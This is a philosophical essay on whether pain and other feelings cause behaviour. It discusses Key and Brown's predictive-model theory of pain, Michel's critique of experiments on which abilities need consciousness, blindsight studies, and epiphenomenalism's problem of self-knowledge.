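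Key and Brown call this an explanation because it involves inference. The brain has contact with the world only through its own nerve activity, so it has to infer what is out there. Their example is an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit. An experimenter delivers five quick taps at the wrist, five in the middle of the forearm and five near the elbow. The person feels fifteen evenly spaced taps hopping up the arm. They conclude that people feel the brain's best guess about the taps and not the taps themselves.

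They also describe experiments by Gazzaniga and LeDoux with a patient known as P.S., whose brain hemispheres could not share information normally. When the researchers showed only the right hemisphere a command to stand up, P.S. stood up. The left hemisphere, which controlled speech and had not seen the command, said that P.S. had needed to stretch. In another case, surgeons stimulated part of a patient's frontal lobe, which made the patient laugh and feel amused. When they asked why, the patient made up something funny about the operating theatre.

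These examples show that people experience guesses and invent reasons for what they do. They support the hypothesis only indirectly, because the rabbit is a guess about where the taps landed, and P.S. and the laughing patient gave spoken reasons after the event. None of these cases shows that a pain is a guess about why someone is moving. It seems more natural to say that the cook's pain is about the burnt hand. Key and Brown partly accept this. They allow that the sharpness or heat of a pain may represent the stimulus, but say that its unpleasantness refers to the cause of the behaviour. The hypnosis experiment that Polger and Sufka described does suggest that the brain handles the intensity and unpleasantness of a pain separately, but not that the unpleasantness is about behaviour.

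### How the model works

Key and Brown's proposed mechanism uses two kinds of model that researchers already use to explain how the brain controls movement. A forward model predicts an output from an input, and an inverse model estimates which input probably produced an output. Weather forecasters use both, since they have to work out what caused the present conditions before they can predict the next ones. In the brain, each kind of model would be a network of nerve cells that learns by comparing its predictions with what happens.

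The model can be set out in four lines:

```
D   →  M   →  movement
D   →  M*                      (first forward model)
M*  →  D*  →  pain             (inverse model)
M*  →  S*  →  sense of moving  (second forward model)
```

D is the driving input, which is everything that goes into producing the movement, including signals from the skin, the position of the arm, what the person sees and what they are attending to. It produces the motor command, M, and the person need not be conscious of any of this. Meanwhile, the first forward model receives a copy of D and predicts the command before the real one is ready. This prediction is M*. The inverse model uses M* to infer D*, the input that would produce such a command. The second forward model uses M* to predict S*, the sensations that the movement will bring. After more processing, the person feels D* as pain and S* as a sense of moving. D*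 and S* also go back into D, so that the brain can adjust the movement as it happens.

Key and Brown say that the brain infers D, despite already having a copy of it, because it has no direct access to what each part of D contributes. Working back from the command picks out the parts that matter. They also say that the inverse model doesn't wait for the real command because the cause would then become known too late, after the behaviour.

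Suppose the cook has let go of the hotplate and is about to go to the tap. Signals from the burnt skin reach the brain along with the sight of the sink, the sound of a pan boiling over and a question from someone in the next room. Together these begin to produce a command to move the hand to the sink. The first forward model predicts that command, and the inverse model infers from the prediction that the damaged skin is responsible, not the pan or the question. The cook feels this inference as a burning pain, so going to the tap makes immediate sense.

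The model fits the first jerk of the arm less well. The spinal cord triggers it, and the arm may already be moving when the signals reach the brain. Key and Brown say that pain explains the jerk as well. If it does, the explanation comes late, although they designed the model to infer the cause before the movement.

The cook who grips a burning handle for a child's sake is a harder case. The motor command is to grip, and the main reason for it is the child. An inverse model working back from that command should infer something about the child, but the cook feels pain. Key and Brown could reply that the brain also predicts a command to let go, which it then suppresses, and that the pain is the inferred cause of this suppressed command. But they think a person nursing a broken arm feels no pain while holding it still because the brain has learned to inhibit the process that causes harmful movements.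 If suppressing a movement also removes the pain, gripping the handle shouldn't hurt.

### Whether an explanation can be useful without having effects

Key and Brown argue that feelings are useful by imagining a half-zombie, a creature that is conscious of its behaviour but lacks feelings that explain it. It finds itself writhing and grimacing without any pain. It has no immediate idea why it is writhing or what to do about it, and it could spend so much effort working this out that it fails to save its own life. Pain spares us this effort by instantly explaining the behaviour.

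If that is right, pain seems to have effects after all, because a creature with pain escapes while one without it wastes time. The same problem arises with evolution, which was the reason given for rejecting epiphenomenalism. Natural selection can favour a feature only if it, or something that comes with it, helps animals survive and reproduce. If pain explained behaviour without changing anything, it would be no more useful to an animal than it is under epiphenomenalism.

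Key and Brown answer that critics confuse explaining with causing. Someone who explains why a volcano erupted doesn't make it erupt, but the explanation may lead people to leave the area. In the same way, pain could explain the cook's jerk without causing it and then cause the cook to check the dial next time. Key and Brown also answer the objection that pain must at least cause an explanation, by saying that the pain is the explanation. That addresses how the explanation arises, but not how it saves the creature effort, which requires it to affect what the brain does next. Key and Brown write that feelings stand in for the causes of behaviour "in subsequent neural processing", which sounds like a causal role.

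The model has the same difficulty. D*, the inferred cause, goes back into the driving input and helps to control the movement. If the cook's pain is D*, the pain helps to control the movement. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who used similar models to explain feelings of acting, treated their direct outputs as the feelings. Key and Brown say that the outputs are unconscious and that the brain produces the feelings from them by further processing. On this view the pain doesn't help to control the movement, unless the further processing also affects behaviour. They don't try to explain how the brain produces feelings. The model alone can't show that feelings do nothing, because that conclusion also needs Distinctness, the premise that identity theorists reject.

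Other researchers think the effects of pain are mostly slow. *Tonic pain modulates neural correlates of associative phasic pain memories* (Hewitt, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual view that brief pain helps animals detect harm and learn to avoid it, while lasting pain leads them to protect themselves as they heal. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* lists comparing, remembering and reporting a pain among the things that follow it. According to *Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness*, pain prompts people to consider what to do instead of reacting automatically, as when someone under a rockfall has to work out which limb is safe to move.

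Key and Brown would say that unconscious processes do all this and that the feeling only explains it. They also regard gut feelings as explanations of decisions the brain has already made. This may be true, but studies of reflexes, seizures and stimulation don't support it, because none of them looked at decisions based on how much something hurts.

In their conclusion, Key and Brown say that feelings inform decisions without having to be "direct causes" of behaviour. This is weaker than the claim that feelings don't cause behaviour, because someone who believes that pain affects a decision, which then leads to a movement, can agree that the pain isn't a direct cause of the movement. If this is all they mean, they have rejected only a crude version of the causal assumption.

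### Pain as a ground for decisions

Brown returned to these problems in two talks in July 2026. In the abstract of one, Brown proposes that pain is a ground for decisions and actions but not a cause of them, and that the cause is a process that gathers "evidence of pain" until the total passes a threshold. Pain marks the neural pathways that cause behaviour as salient, making them stand out. Brown argues that pain isn't epiphenomenal, because the best explanation of a decision has to mention it.

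Philosophers use "grounding" for a kind of explanation in which one fact holds because of another without being caused by it. For example, a shirt is red because it is scarlet, but being scarlet doesn't cause it to be red. Brown (2026) notes in the abstract of the other talk that causal closure may seem to imply that one physical event can explain another only by causing it. Grounding is one way to resist that inference, and Brown thinks there may be others.

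Some explanations succeed without citing causes, such as Euler's proof about the bridges of Königsberg. But it isn't clear that grounding keeps pain out of the causes of behaviour. A scarlet shirt is red by being scarlet, so a bystander who notices it because it is red notices it because of its shade. If a pain grounds a decision in the same way, the decision consists at least partly of the pain, and the pain helps to cause whatever the decision causes. "Ground" can also mean a reason, as in a judge's grounds for a ruling, but something is one of the judge's reasons for ruling that way only if it affects the judge.

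The same problem affects evidence gathering. If the process detects pain, the pain presumably affects it, just as heat affects a thermometer. If it detects only the nerve activity that comes with pain, the cook would make the same decision without the pain, so the decision gives us no reason to think that the pain has a use. Marking a pathway as salient also helps only if something responds to the mark. The abstracts don't go into these details, and Brown may have answers. In a project summary for the University of Queensland, Brown describes the function of feelings as fitting behaviour into an organism's model of itself and what it can do. This could well be useful, but again only if the organism uses the model.

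### Halligan and Oakley, and Wegner

Halligan and Oakley also deny that pain causes pain behaviour. They think that unconscious systems put together a personal narrative, a running account of what the person perceives, thinks and does, and that awareness merely accompanies it. People benefit from sharing parts of the narrative with others. This view avoids the half-zombie problem, because the benefits come from the unconscious systems and from what people tell one another. But it leaves the hurting itself with no function, which is the result Key and Brown were trying to avoid.

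The psychologist Daniel Wegner took a position between the two. He argued that the feeling of consciously willing an action doesn't cause it, and that people have this feeling when a thought comes just before an action, fits it, and the action has no other obvious cause. In an experiment published in 1999, he and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a computer cursor together over pictures of small objects. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other heard words through headphones. Participants were more inclined to say that they had meant to stop there when they heard the object's name between one and five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or just afterwards.

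This shows that people can feel they intended something when they didn't, but not that their intentions do nothing when the feeling is correct. Still, Wegner's view resembles Key and Brown's. He compared the feeling of will to an emotion, and thought it lets people identify which actions are their own and make sense of their behaviour, but doesn't cause that behaviour.

The main difference is that Wegner allowed the feeling to have other effects. He thought it gives people a sense of control, which they need for their well-being, and contributes to their status as moral agents. Key and Brown regard this as an admission that feelings can cause other feelings, and don't follow him. But a similar view of pain would solve several of their problems. The cook's pain would explain the jerk of the arm without causing it, and would then influence whether the cook goes to the tap and how carefully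 they reach over that stove again. A half-zombie would be worse off because it lacked that influence. Key and Brown would have to give up the claim that feelings never cause behaviour, but they could keep their account of the jerk.

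## Experiments on which abilities need conscious states

Experiments can partly test claims like Wegner's that a conscious feeling has effects. Experimenters pick an ability, such as learning that one event predicts another, and check whether people still have it when they aren't conscious of what they are responding to. Much of this work is on vision, because it is far easier to show people a picture they don't notice than to injure them without their feeling pain.

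### Seen and unseen pictures

In *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco describe several ways to keep a picture out of awareness. Experimenters can show it faintly or very briefly, show another pattern just before or after it (masking), or show each eye a different image so that the person sees only one of them. If people can do a task when they see the picture and fail when they don't, researchers usually conclude that the task needs consciousness.

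Researchers use these results to look for consciousness in animals. If people can learn something only when they are conscious of it, an animal that learns it may be conscious too. The philosopher Matthias Michel calls the abilities that researchers treat this way "the List", which includes planning, remembering particular events, recognising oneself in a mirror and responding to painkillers. Each ability is also a possible answer to the modest form of the reverse question, because conscious states might make it possible when unconscious ones might not.

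Michel argued in a January 2026 paper, *Consciousness Doesn't Do That*, that we have little reason to accept the List. Grilo (2026) set out the argument in detail, with Michel's approval, in a post with the same title. In the abstract of an earlier talk, published by Rutgers University's cognitive science centre (RuCCS, 2025), Michel wrote more bluntly that until researchers run better experiments, finding these abilities in animals "should not convince the skeptics one bit".

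### Giving consciousness too much credit

Some abilities are on the List because they seem obviously to need consciousness. For example, an animal seems unlikely to dose itself with painkillers unless it feels pain. Michel thinks such judgements rest on two fallacies.

The Consciousness-Only fallacy is to infer that something needs consciousness because people are conscious when they do it. For example, if a car comes towards you, you may freeze, sweat and feel afraid. LeDoux has argued that an unconscious system for detecting threats produces the freezing and sweating, even though the fear seems to cause them because it is the most noticeable part of the reaction.

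The Consciousness-First fallacy is harder to spot. A conscious state does help to produce the behaviour, and the mistake is to assume that it helps because it is conscious. Michel's example is remembering the angle of a tilted line for a few seconds. Many people do this by picturing the line, but people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, do just as well, and among people who have images, more vivid ones don't help. Researchers can also work out the angle from activity in the visual cortex of people with aphantasia, and their estimates are more accurate when those people remember it better. So an unconscious representation seems to be enough for the task.

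This assumes that people with aphantasia are right that they have no mental images. People who do have images may use them, though the finding about vividness makes this less likely.

Introspection encourages both mistakes because it doesn't reveal what happens unconsciously. When you decide against the hamburger on a menu, you notice yourself resisting it. If an unconscious process had stopped you from thinking of the hamburger at all, you would have noticed nothing. People therefore probably overestimate how much of their self-control is conscious. The cook also can't tell by introspection whether the burn had to hurt for them to learn to check the dial.

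### Signal strength

Michel thinks that most experiments on which abilities need conscious states fail to separate consciousness from signal strength. Signal strength is how well a subject can discriminate a stimulus, whether or not they consciously perceive it. A sudden blast of noise produces a strong signal, and a faint pattern flashed for a tenth of a second produces a weak one. Signal strength also depends on the perceiver. A short-sighted person gets a stronger signal from a road sign with glasses on, and paying attention can strengthen the signal from an unchanged stimulus.

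Nearly every way of keeping a picture out of awareness also weakens the signal, which makes signal strength a confound. When people fail at a task with unseen pictures, they may have failed because they weren't conscious of the pictures or because too little information got through.

Michel gave an extreme case in the comments on *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Suppose experimenters made people "unconscious" of pictures by giving them glasses so blurry that the wearers were legally blind. Every task that involves vision would then seem to need consciousness. Michel added that he could design an experiment tomorrow that found no unconscious Pavlovian conditioning, which is simple learning in which one stimulus comes to predict another, by making the picture barely visible and following it with a strong noise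 pattern. The result would be worthless, because there is good evidence that this learning can happen unconsciously.

The confound also explains why some abilities survive in these experiments and others don't. Michel says he could match an Olympic weightlifter at lifting 20 grams, and that the difference between them would show only with heavy weights. Likewise, a weak signal may be enough for an easy task but not for a hard one. Experiments would then seem to show that hard tasks need consciousness and easy ones don't, even if consciousness made no difference to either.

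One remedy is to show the same picture every time and let awareness vary by itself. *Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing* (2013) describes a design in which participants report after each trial whether they saw the picture, and the experimenters sort the trials by these reports. This keeps the stimulus constant, but perhaps not the signal in Michel's sense, because people may have been paying more attention on the trials when they saw the picture.

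### Learning without awareness

Trace conditioning is the classic candidate for an ability that needs conscious states. An experimenter repeatedly plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at a person's eye, until the person blinks at the tone. In trace conditioning there is a gap of, say, a second between the tone and the puff, while in delay conditioning there is none. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned across the gap only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff, but without a gap they learned whether or not they had noticed.

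All of these people could hear the tone, but some lacked awareness of how the tone and the puff were related. The experiment is therefore at best evidence about that kind of awareness.

Michel cites several findings against the idea that trace conditioning needs consciousness. People who have been told how the stimuli are related still fail to learn if something distracts them, and distraction during the gap between the stimuli impairs learning in mice. Trace conditioning can also happen during sleep and under anaesthesia. To explain the effect of distraction, he proposes that attention suppresses the signals people ignore, so a distraction weakens the signal from the tone. This matters more when there is a gap because learning across a gap is harder.

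The sleep and anaesthesia findings are the most important because they bear on whether learning requires knowing about the relation. If a sleeper can learn across the gap without knowing about the relation, that knowledge isn't necessary. The distraction findings show only that the knowledge isn't enough for learning, so it could still be necessary.

Instrumental learning, which is learning to do something because of its results, is closer to what the cook learns at the stove. The idea that feelings drive this learning goes back, according to LeDoux, to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose "law of effect" held that feelings of pleasure and pain stamp in behaviour. More recently, Skora and colleagues found that people failed at instrumental learning when masking or a similar technique kept them from seeing the stimuli, and concluded that this kind of learning requires consciousness.

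Michel replies that much simpler systems can learn to avoid harm. A rat's spinal cord can learn after surgeons have cut its connection to the brain. In the usual experiment, the rat's leg gets a shock whenever it straightens, and the spinal cord learns to keep the leg bent. Headless cockroaches can learn to avoid shocks to a leg in much the same way. So this kind of learning doesn't require a brain, or presumably pain. This is a problem for Thorndike's law, but the cook's learning is more complicated. The cook learns about a dial from a single burn and uses that knowledge days later, which a spinal cord can't do.

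Michel's other example is blindsight, which can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain where most visual signals first reach the cortex. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field. But in some tasks, such as guessing whether an experimenter flashed an X or an O there, they can be right up to 90% of the time. In a study by Kato and colleagues, monkeys with similar damage learned to move their eyes to a hidden area of the screen, guided by a cue in the blind part of their visual field. They didn't seem to know the cue had appeared, because they went on searching after they had found the area.

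Michel thinks Skora's participants failed because masking degrades a signal so severely that it is useless for learning, whereas blindsight removes awareness but leaves much of the signal intact. This explanation assumes that people and monkeys with blindsight are unconscious of what they respond to.

### Equal accuracy and unequal awareness

If signal strength is the problem, experimenters can solve it by comparing conditions in which people discriminate equally well but differ in what they are conscious of. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham did this with healthy people in 2006, using a form of masking to create two conditions. Participants identified shapes equally accurately in both but reported seeing them more often in one.

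A man known as GY has lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain, and says he has no visual experience of stationary things in the right half of his visual field. Persaud, Davidson and colleagues, in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight* (2011), matched his accuracy in the blind and normal fields. He was still better in the normal field at telling his correct answers from his mistakes. This ability to judge one's own mental performance is called metacognition. Researchers can measure it by letting someone bet on each answer, because a person who knows when they are right will bet more on correct answers. Since GY's accuracy was the same in both fields, signal strength doesn't explain why his metacognition was worse in the blind one.

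Metacognition was worse in the blind field. Morales and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people with blindsight can still judge better than chance whether their answers there are correct. The result suggests that conscious seeing improves metacognition but doesn't show that metacognition requires it.

In *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008), Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to report the opposite location. He could do this in his normal field, but in his blind field he tended to report the real location, and he made more mistakes as the pattern's contrast increased.

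The pattern in GY's blind field seems to have triggered his habit of reporting where something is, and a stronger pattern triggered it more strongly. He could override the habit only in his normal field. This is a better explanation than weak signals alone, because higher contrast should have helped if weak signals were the only problem.

Michel uses this as a standard for judging animal experiments. In 2021 Ben-Haim and colleagues tested people and rhesus monkeys in a task where a cue on one side of a screen meant that a target would appear on the other. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species learned to look away from it and found the target faster. A 33-millisecond cue slowed them down. The researchers concluded that the monkeys, like the people, were conscious of the longer cue. Michel objects that a 33-millisecond cue may be too weak a signal to learn a rule from. People succeeded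 with it after the experimenters told them the rule, but the hint may have made them more alert, strengthening the signal. He would be convinced if a stronger cue made performance worse while remaining unconscious, as it did for GY.

On Michel's account, the remaining evidence is preliminary and links consciousness to metacognition and to overriding a habitual response to follow a new rule. The second link would matter for pain if it carried over from vision. The cook who grips a burning handle for a child's sake is overriding a strong tendency to let go, and perhaps people can do this only when they can feel the danger. This is a guess, since the experiments used striped patterns. The main results for both abilities also come from one man with brain damage, and the blind part of his visual field may differ from the normal part in ways other than awareness.

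### Height and bone length

Schwitzgebel accepts much of Michel's criticism, including his doubts about trace conditioning, but questions whether signal strength is a confound. If being conscious of something partly consists in being able to discriminate it, holding discrimination constant removes part of what the experiment was meant to study.

Michel and Lau both discuss an example of this mistake. Someone who wants to know whether being tall helps in basketball or dating would be foolish to compare only people whose bones are equally long, because taller people just are people with longer bones. Michel and Lau reply that consciousness and signal strength, unlike height and bone length, can vary separately, as they do in blindsight.

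Schwitzgebel points out that height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A study could therefore hold bone length constant by comparing the same people's success at dating in the morning and at night, but this would remove nearly all of the effect of height. Similarly, some energetic people aren't sociable, but being energetic is one part of being extraverted, so a study of how extraversion affects popularity shouldn't hold energy constant.

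Whether signal strength is part of consciousness depends on what consciousness is. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious if its content is widely available in the brain for uses such as reporting, remembering and planning. If discriminating a stimulus is one of those uses, holding discrimination constant removes part of consciousness from the comparison. Schwitzgebel argues, without claiming that the theory is true, that Michel's method is safe only if the theory is false, so using the method against it would be circular.

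Michel replied that supporters of global workspace theory can't say that people discriminate things only through the workspace, because people also do so unconsciously. Supporters could say instead that the workspace improves discrimination, but then any difference in the signal that arises before it reaches the workspace is still a confound. He also stressed how widely consciousness and signal strength can diverge. People can report a stimulus far less often while their accuracy stays high, and Trevethan and colleagues (2006) found that a patient known as DB could detect a pattern at 8% contrast in his blind field but needed 12% in his sighted one. Conversely, when brain cells are more excitable just before a picture appears, people are more confident, report seeing more, and report things that aren't there more often, but they discriminate no better.

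Schwitzgebel is right that such cases don't prove that signal strength lies outside consciousness, but most of Michel's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Michel said in the same exchange that he could settle for a weaker requirement, that the "unconscious" condition contain some useful unconscious vision. Masking experiments may not meet even that requirement, whatever consciousness turns out to be.

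The objection is a more serious problem for his list of abilities that still seem to need consciousness when accuracy is matched. If discrimination is part of consciousness, experiments that match accuracy will miss anything consciousness does by improving discrimination. Metacognition and overriding habits would then be only the abilities that are easiest to separate from signal strength, and consciousness might contribute to many others.

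### Whether blindsight is unconscious

The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that blindsight is unconscious. He thinks patients have weak conscious vision in the blind field and are cautious about reporting it. Someone with only a faint impression of a flicker may reasonably say "I didn't see it", and then use the impression when the experimenter insists on a guess. It is difficult to tell such caution from a real lack of experience, which Michel calls the criterion problem in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* (2022).

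In 2015 Megan Peters and Lau tried to avoid the problem in people with normal vision. Participants judged which way a striped pattern was tilted in each of two intervals, then bet on the judgement they were more confident about. Unknown to them, one of the intervals sometimes contained no pattern. If people can perceive a pattern without any awareness, they should sometimes judge the tilt correctly but bet at random between the two intervals. Peters and Lau instead found that whenever people could judge the tilt, they also tended to bet on the interval with the pattern. Caution about saying "seen" can't explain the result, since participants only had to compare two intervals. Sceptics took it as evidence against unconscious perception in general.

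Michel replied that the two tasks tested awareness of different things. Someone who sees a greyish blob in one interval and nothing in the other has a good reason to bet on the blob, even if they aren't conscious of its tilt. They may still perceive the tilt unconsciously and use it to answer. He concluded that experimenters may often underestimate unconscious perception. His argument shows that the experiment is compatible with unconscious perception, but it doesn't provide evidence for it.

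Michel and Lau responded to Phillips on blindsight in a 2021 paper. They conceded that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli, but argued that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's ability to discriminate would suggest, and that this mismatch is what makes blindsight interesting. One of the key studies compared the patient GY's answers when asked whether a stimulus had appeared with his answers when asked which of two intervals contained it.

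If Phillips is right, Kato's monkeys may have learned from cues that they dimly saw, and Michel loses some of his best evidence that instrumental learning can be unconscious. He would still have the evidence from spinal cords and headless cockroaches. GY's results would still be useful, because he would be less aware in one field than in the other at the same accuracy. But they would show only the effect of being more aware, which is a weaker result than showing the effect of being conscious at all. The signal-strength problem would remain whether or not Phillips is right, because masked pictures carry weak signals.

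### The neural activity behind the difference

All of these experiments need a way to tell whether a person is conscious of something, and researchers rely on what the person reports or deliberately does. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, argues that a report is just as good evidence that the information was available to the person for reasoning and action as that the person was conscious of it. Every clear case of consciousness is therefore also a case of such availability, so it is hard to see how an experiment could tell which of the two an ability needs.

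Metacognition is especially exposed to this problem. According to Morales and colleagues, researchers often use people's confidence in their answers to measure whether they were conscious of what they saw. If the measure of consciousness is itself metacognitive, it is unsurprising that consciousness and metacognition go together. The evidence that GY lacks visual experience doesn't depend on his bets, because he also says that he sees nothing, but that report is a judgement about his own mind too.

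Even if researchers solved these problems and showed that people can override a habit only when they are conscious of what triggers it, conscious and unconscious states would still differ in the brain. When Persaud and colleagues matched GY's accuracy in his normal and blind fields, stimuli in the normal field produced more activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. An identity theorist can say that some of this activity is the conscious seeing, and an epiphenomenalist can say that it only causes the seeing. Both would expect GY to place the same bets.

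The experiments also compare being conscious of something with not being conscious of it, without examining how the conscious state feels. The hypnosis study of people with a hand in hot water came closer to varying a feeling by itself. But activity in the anterior cingulate cortex varied along with the unpleasantness, so either could explain any difference in people's later behavior.

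## Whether we could know our feelings if they caused nothing

When GY says that he sees nothing in part of his visual field, researchers mostly believe him, just as a doctor believes a patient who says that something hurts. Both assume that what people feel affects what they say. Epiphenomenalists deny this. They think brain activity makes the cook say "I'm in pain", and the pain of the burn contributes nothing. Many philosophers reject epiphenomenalism on the grounds that if it were true, nobody could know that they had feelings, and so nobody could know that epiphenomenalism was true.

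### The causal requirement

Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, because epiphenomenalists would be undermining their own claims. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, gives a version from the philosopher William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism:

1. Causal requirement: a report of a feeling can express knowledge only if the feeling helped to cause the report.
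2. According to epiphenomenalism, feelings do not help to cause reports of them.
3. Therefore, if epiphenomenalism is true, reports of feelings cannot express knowledge.

Epiphenomenalists hold that feelings don't help to cause reports, so they have to reject the causal requirement. They can't avoid this by saying that pain causes only a private belief that one is in pain, because beliefs lead people to speak and act, for example by looking for a tap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if pain caused the belief and the belief affected the body, pain would affect the body too.

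If epiphenomenalism meant that we couldn't know our feelings, this would also damage the case for it, which relies on claims about feelings, such as that injuries usually hurt. Jackson's case began with Mary, who learns something when she first sees colour. *The Knowledge Argument and Epiphenomenalism* (Nagasawa 2009) discusses an objection, reached independently by several philosophers, that epiphenomenalism undermines Jackson's argument. If seeing red has no physical effects, it isn't what makes Mary say "So that's what red looks like".

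Much of the objection's force comes from the thought that the cook would say "I'm in pain" with or without the pain. This is false if it means that the cook would say so on a day without a burn, because the brain activity that prompts the words would be missing too. But epiphenomenalists have to agree if it means that the cook would say so if the same brain activity occurred under different laws of nature and produced no pain. They disagree with their critics about which of these possibilities matters for knowledge.

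### Knowledge through a common cause

Robinson thinks the causal requirement seems obvious because it holds for perception. In Strøm-Hansen's example, someone knows there is a penguin in the bathtub only if the penguin helped to cause the belief, perhaps because the person saw it. Robinson denies that people's knowledge of their own feelings has to work the same way.

His argument sets the epiphenomenalist's diagram beside an interactionist one. M is again the cook's pain, and the last of the brain events, P3, leads to the words:

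```
Interactionist:     P1  →  M  →  P2  →  P3  →  "I'm in pain"

Epiphenomenalist:   M
                    ↑
                    P1  →  P2  →  P3  →  "I'm in pain"
```

Interactionists think that P3 conveys knowledge of the pain. But even in their diagram the pain directly causes only P2, and someone who examined P3 alone couldn't tell which diagram was right. Robinson suggests that P3 conveys knowledge because it wouldn't occur unless the pain had just occurred. This is also true in the epiphenomenalist's diagram, where P1 is the only cause of P2 and always causes the pain as well. On this view, causation matters to knowledge only because it ensures that the report and the feeling occur together, and a common cause can ensure this too.

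People can learn about one thing from another when both have the same cause. A sailor who sees a barometer fall can know that a storm is coming, although the storm didn't cause the reading. But sailors trust barometers because people have compared the readings with storms, which they can observe separately. It is hard to see how anyone could compare reports of pain with pain in this way if pain has no effects.

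Robinson also argued that the causal requirement leads to an endless regress. If a pain has to cause a second mental event for the person to know about the pain, the second event has to cause a third for the person to know about that one, and so on. Strøm-Hansen, who otherwise defends Robinson, rejects this argument because a person can know about a pain without also knowing about the belief it causes. Robinson doesn't need the regress, since he only has to show that there is a way to know about a feeling other than through its effects.

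Epiphenomenalists can also appeal to the way people learn words for sensations. A child looks at a tomato and hears an adult say "red". The tomato causes one kind of brain event and the word causes another, and the child's brain learns to associate the two. Later, brain events of the first kind lead the child to describe a sensation as "red". According to epiphenomenalists, those events also cause the sensation. So as long as the child's brain is working properly, the child uses the right word for the sensation that red things normally cause in them. Illness and slips of the tongue can cause mistakes, but that is true on any view.

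This reply explains how people come to use the right word for a sensation, assuming they have one, but it doesn't show that they have one. If tomatoes gave the child the sensation that other people get from cucumbers, the child would still learn to call it "red". The child would also learn to say "red" if tomatoes caused no sensation at all.

### Sand grains and a stopped clock

The philosopher Dwayne Moore objected in 2012 that a common cause is not enough for knowledge. In his example, as Strøm-Hansen describes it, a twig floating down a stream hits a rock and knocks off two grains of sand, which take different forks of the stream. One comes to rest against the bank, and the other floats on for a kilometre until a log catches it. The same collision set both grains moving, but what happens to one is irrelevant to what happens to the other. Moore thought that on Robinson's account the pain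 is just as irrelevant to the report.

But the two grains end up where they do by accident, whereas epiphenomenalists believe that a law links P1 to pain. Moore replied by changing the example so that one grain lodges against the bank only if the other lodges against the log, and still thought that neither grain was relevant to the other. The changed example seems to help Robinson, because someone who knew about the link and found one grain could work out where the other was. Strøm-Hansen adds that Moore assumes that relevance requires causation, which Robinson denies.

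Moore also argued that Robinson's account makes true reports a matter of luck, using Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. A man looks at a clock showing 5:40 and correctly believes that it is 5:40, but the clock stopped exactly a day earlier. He is right by luck, so he doesn't know the time. Moore pointed out that the brain event behind the cook's words could have come with an itch or with jealousy if the laws had been different. But unlike the stopped clock, the brain event would be unreliable only under different laws. Strøm-Hansen replies that if this possibility prevented knowledge, nobody could know how the planets move, because the laws of gravity could have been different too.

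### Evidence for the laws

These replies assume that the laws linking brain events to feelings hold. Moore asked how an epiphenomenalist could know this. People can't observe their own neurons by introspection, and even if they watched a brain scan while attending to their feelings, they would find only that certain brain events and feelings had occurred together.

Michael Pauen had already developed this doubt further in a 2006 paper, summarised in PhilPeople's *Michael Pauen*. Epiphenomenalists accept that feelings could have varied without any physical difference, but say that the actual laws prevent it. Pauen argued that if feelings have no effects, nobody could detect such variation by experiment or introspection. So nobody could establish that the laws hold, and feelings might vary independently of brain events in any number of cases.

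Memory is the main difficulty. Even if the cook knows exactly what the burn feels like now, the cook has to compare it with earlier burns to find evidence of a law. But if feelings have no physical effects, the earlier pains left no trace in the cook's brain. The brain events that came with those pains left the traces, and would have left the same ones if the burns had tickled or felt like nothing.

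According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Staudacher replied that Pauen's demand is like asking people to prove that they are not brains in vats. Most people think they can know about tables and chairs without proving this, and nobody expects physicists to prove it before they do physics. Staudacher also argued that one can raise similar doubts about interactionism. The encyclopedia adds an example for physicalism, in which pain is identical to brain activity combined with a phase of the moon, while memories depend only on the brain activity. Burns would then hurt only at certain times of the month, but people would remember all of them as painful.

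Nobody takes the idea of the moon seriously, surely because it is needlessly complicated. Epiphenomenalists can similarly say that a constant link between brain events and feelings is simpler than an erratic one. But it would be simpler still if brain events never came with feelings. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers accepts that if our evidence left open that we were zombies, we should conclude that we are, because the world would then be simpler. So Staudacher's answer helps epiphenomenalists only if they have some other way of knowing that feelings occur at all.

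### Direct acquaintance with feelings

Chalmers thinks people know directly that they are conscious. He denies that we can know a feeling only if it causes our belief about it, but he also thinks a reliable link like Robinson's isn't enough. A causal or reliable link could be missing without the person noticing, as with a brain in a vat that seems to see a chair. But things could not seem to someone just as they do now if that person were not conscious, because how things seem to a person is partly a matter of what they are experiencing.

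According to Chalmers, having a feeling is itself what justifies the belief that one has it. He calls the relation between people and their feelings acquaintance. It is more basic than belief, since people have many feelings that they never form beliefs about. People can still be wrong about their feelings, for example when they are distracted. Chalmers notes that the philosopher Charles Siewert defended a similar view of self-knowledge with no sympathy for the idea that feelings explain nothing, which counts against any suspicion that Chalmers invented acquaintance to save his theory.

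The cook's zombie twin also says "I'm in pain", and for the same physical reasons. Chalmers holds that only the cook's belief is justified, because the twin has no pain to serve as evidence. One objection is that the cook would have formed the belief even without the pain. Chalmers replies that the lack of evidence in that imaginary case doesn't remove the evidence in the actual one. He adds that the justification belongs to the whole person, who has nonphysical properties as well as a brain.

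Chalmers is less convincing about memory. He says the cook can remember yesterday's pain if yesterday's belief about it, justified by acquaintance at the time, caused today's belief. But the cook would have today's belief even without yesterday's pain, so acquaintance can answer a doubt about present feelings but not Pauen's doubt about past ones.

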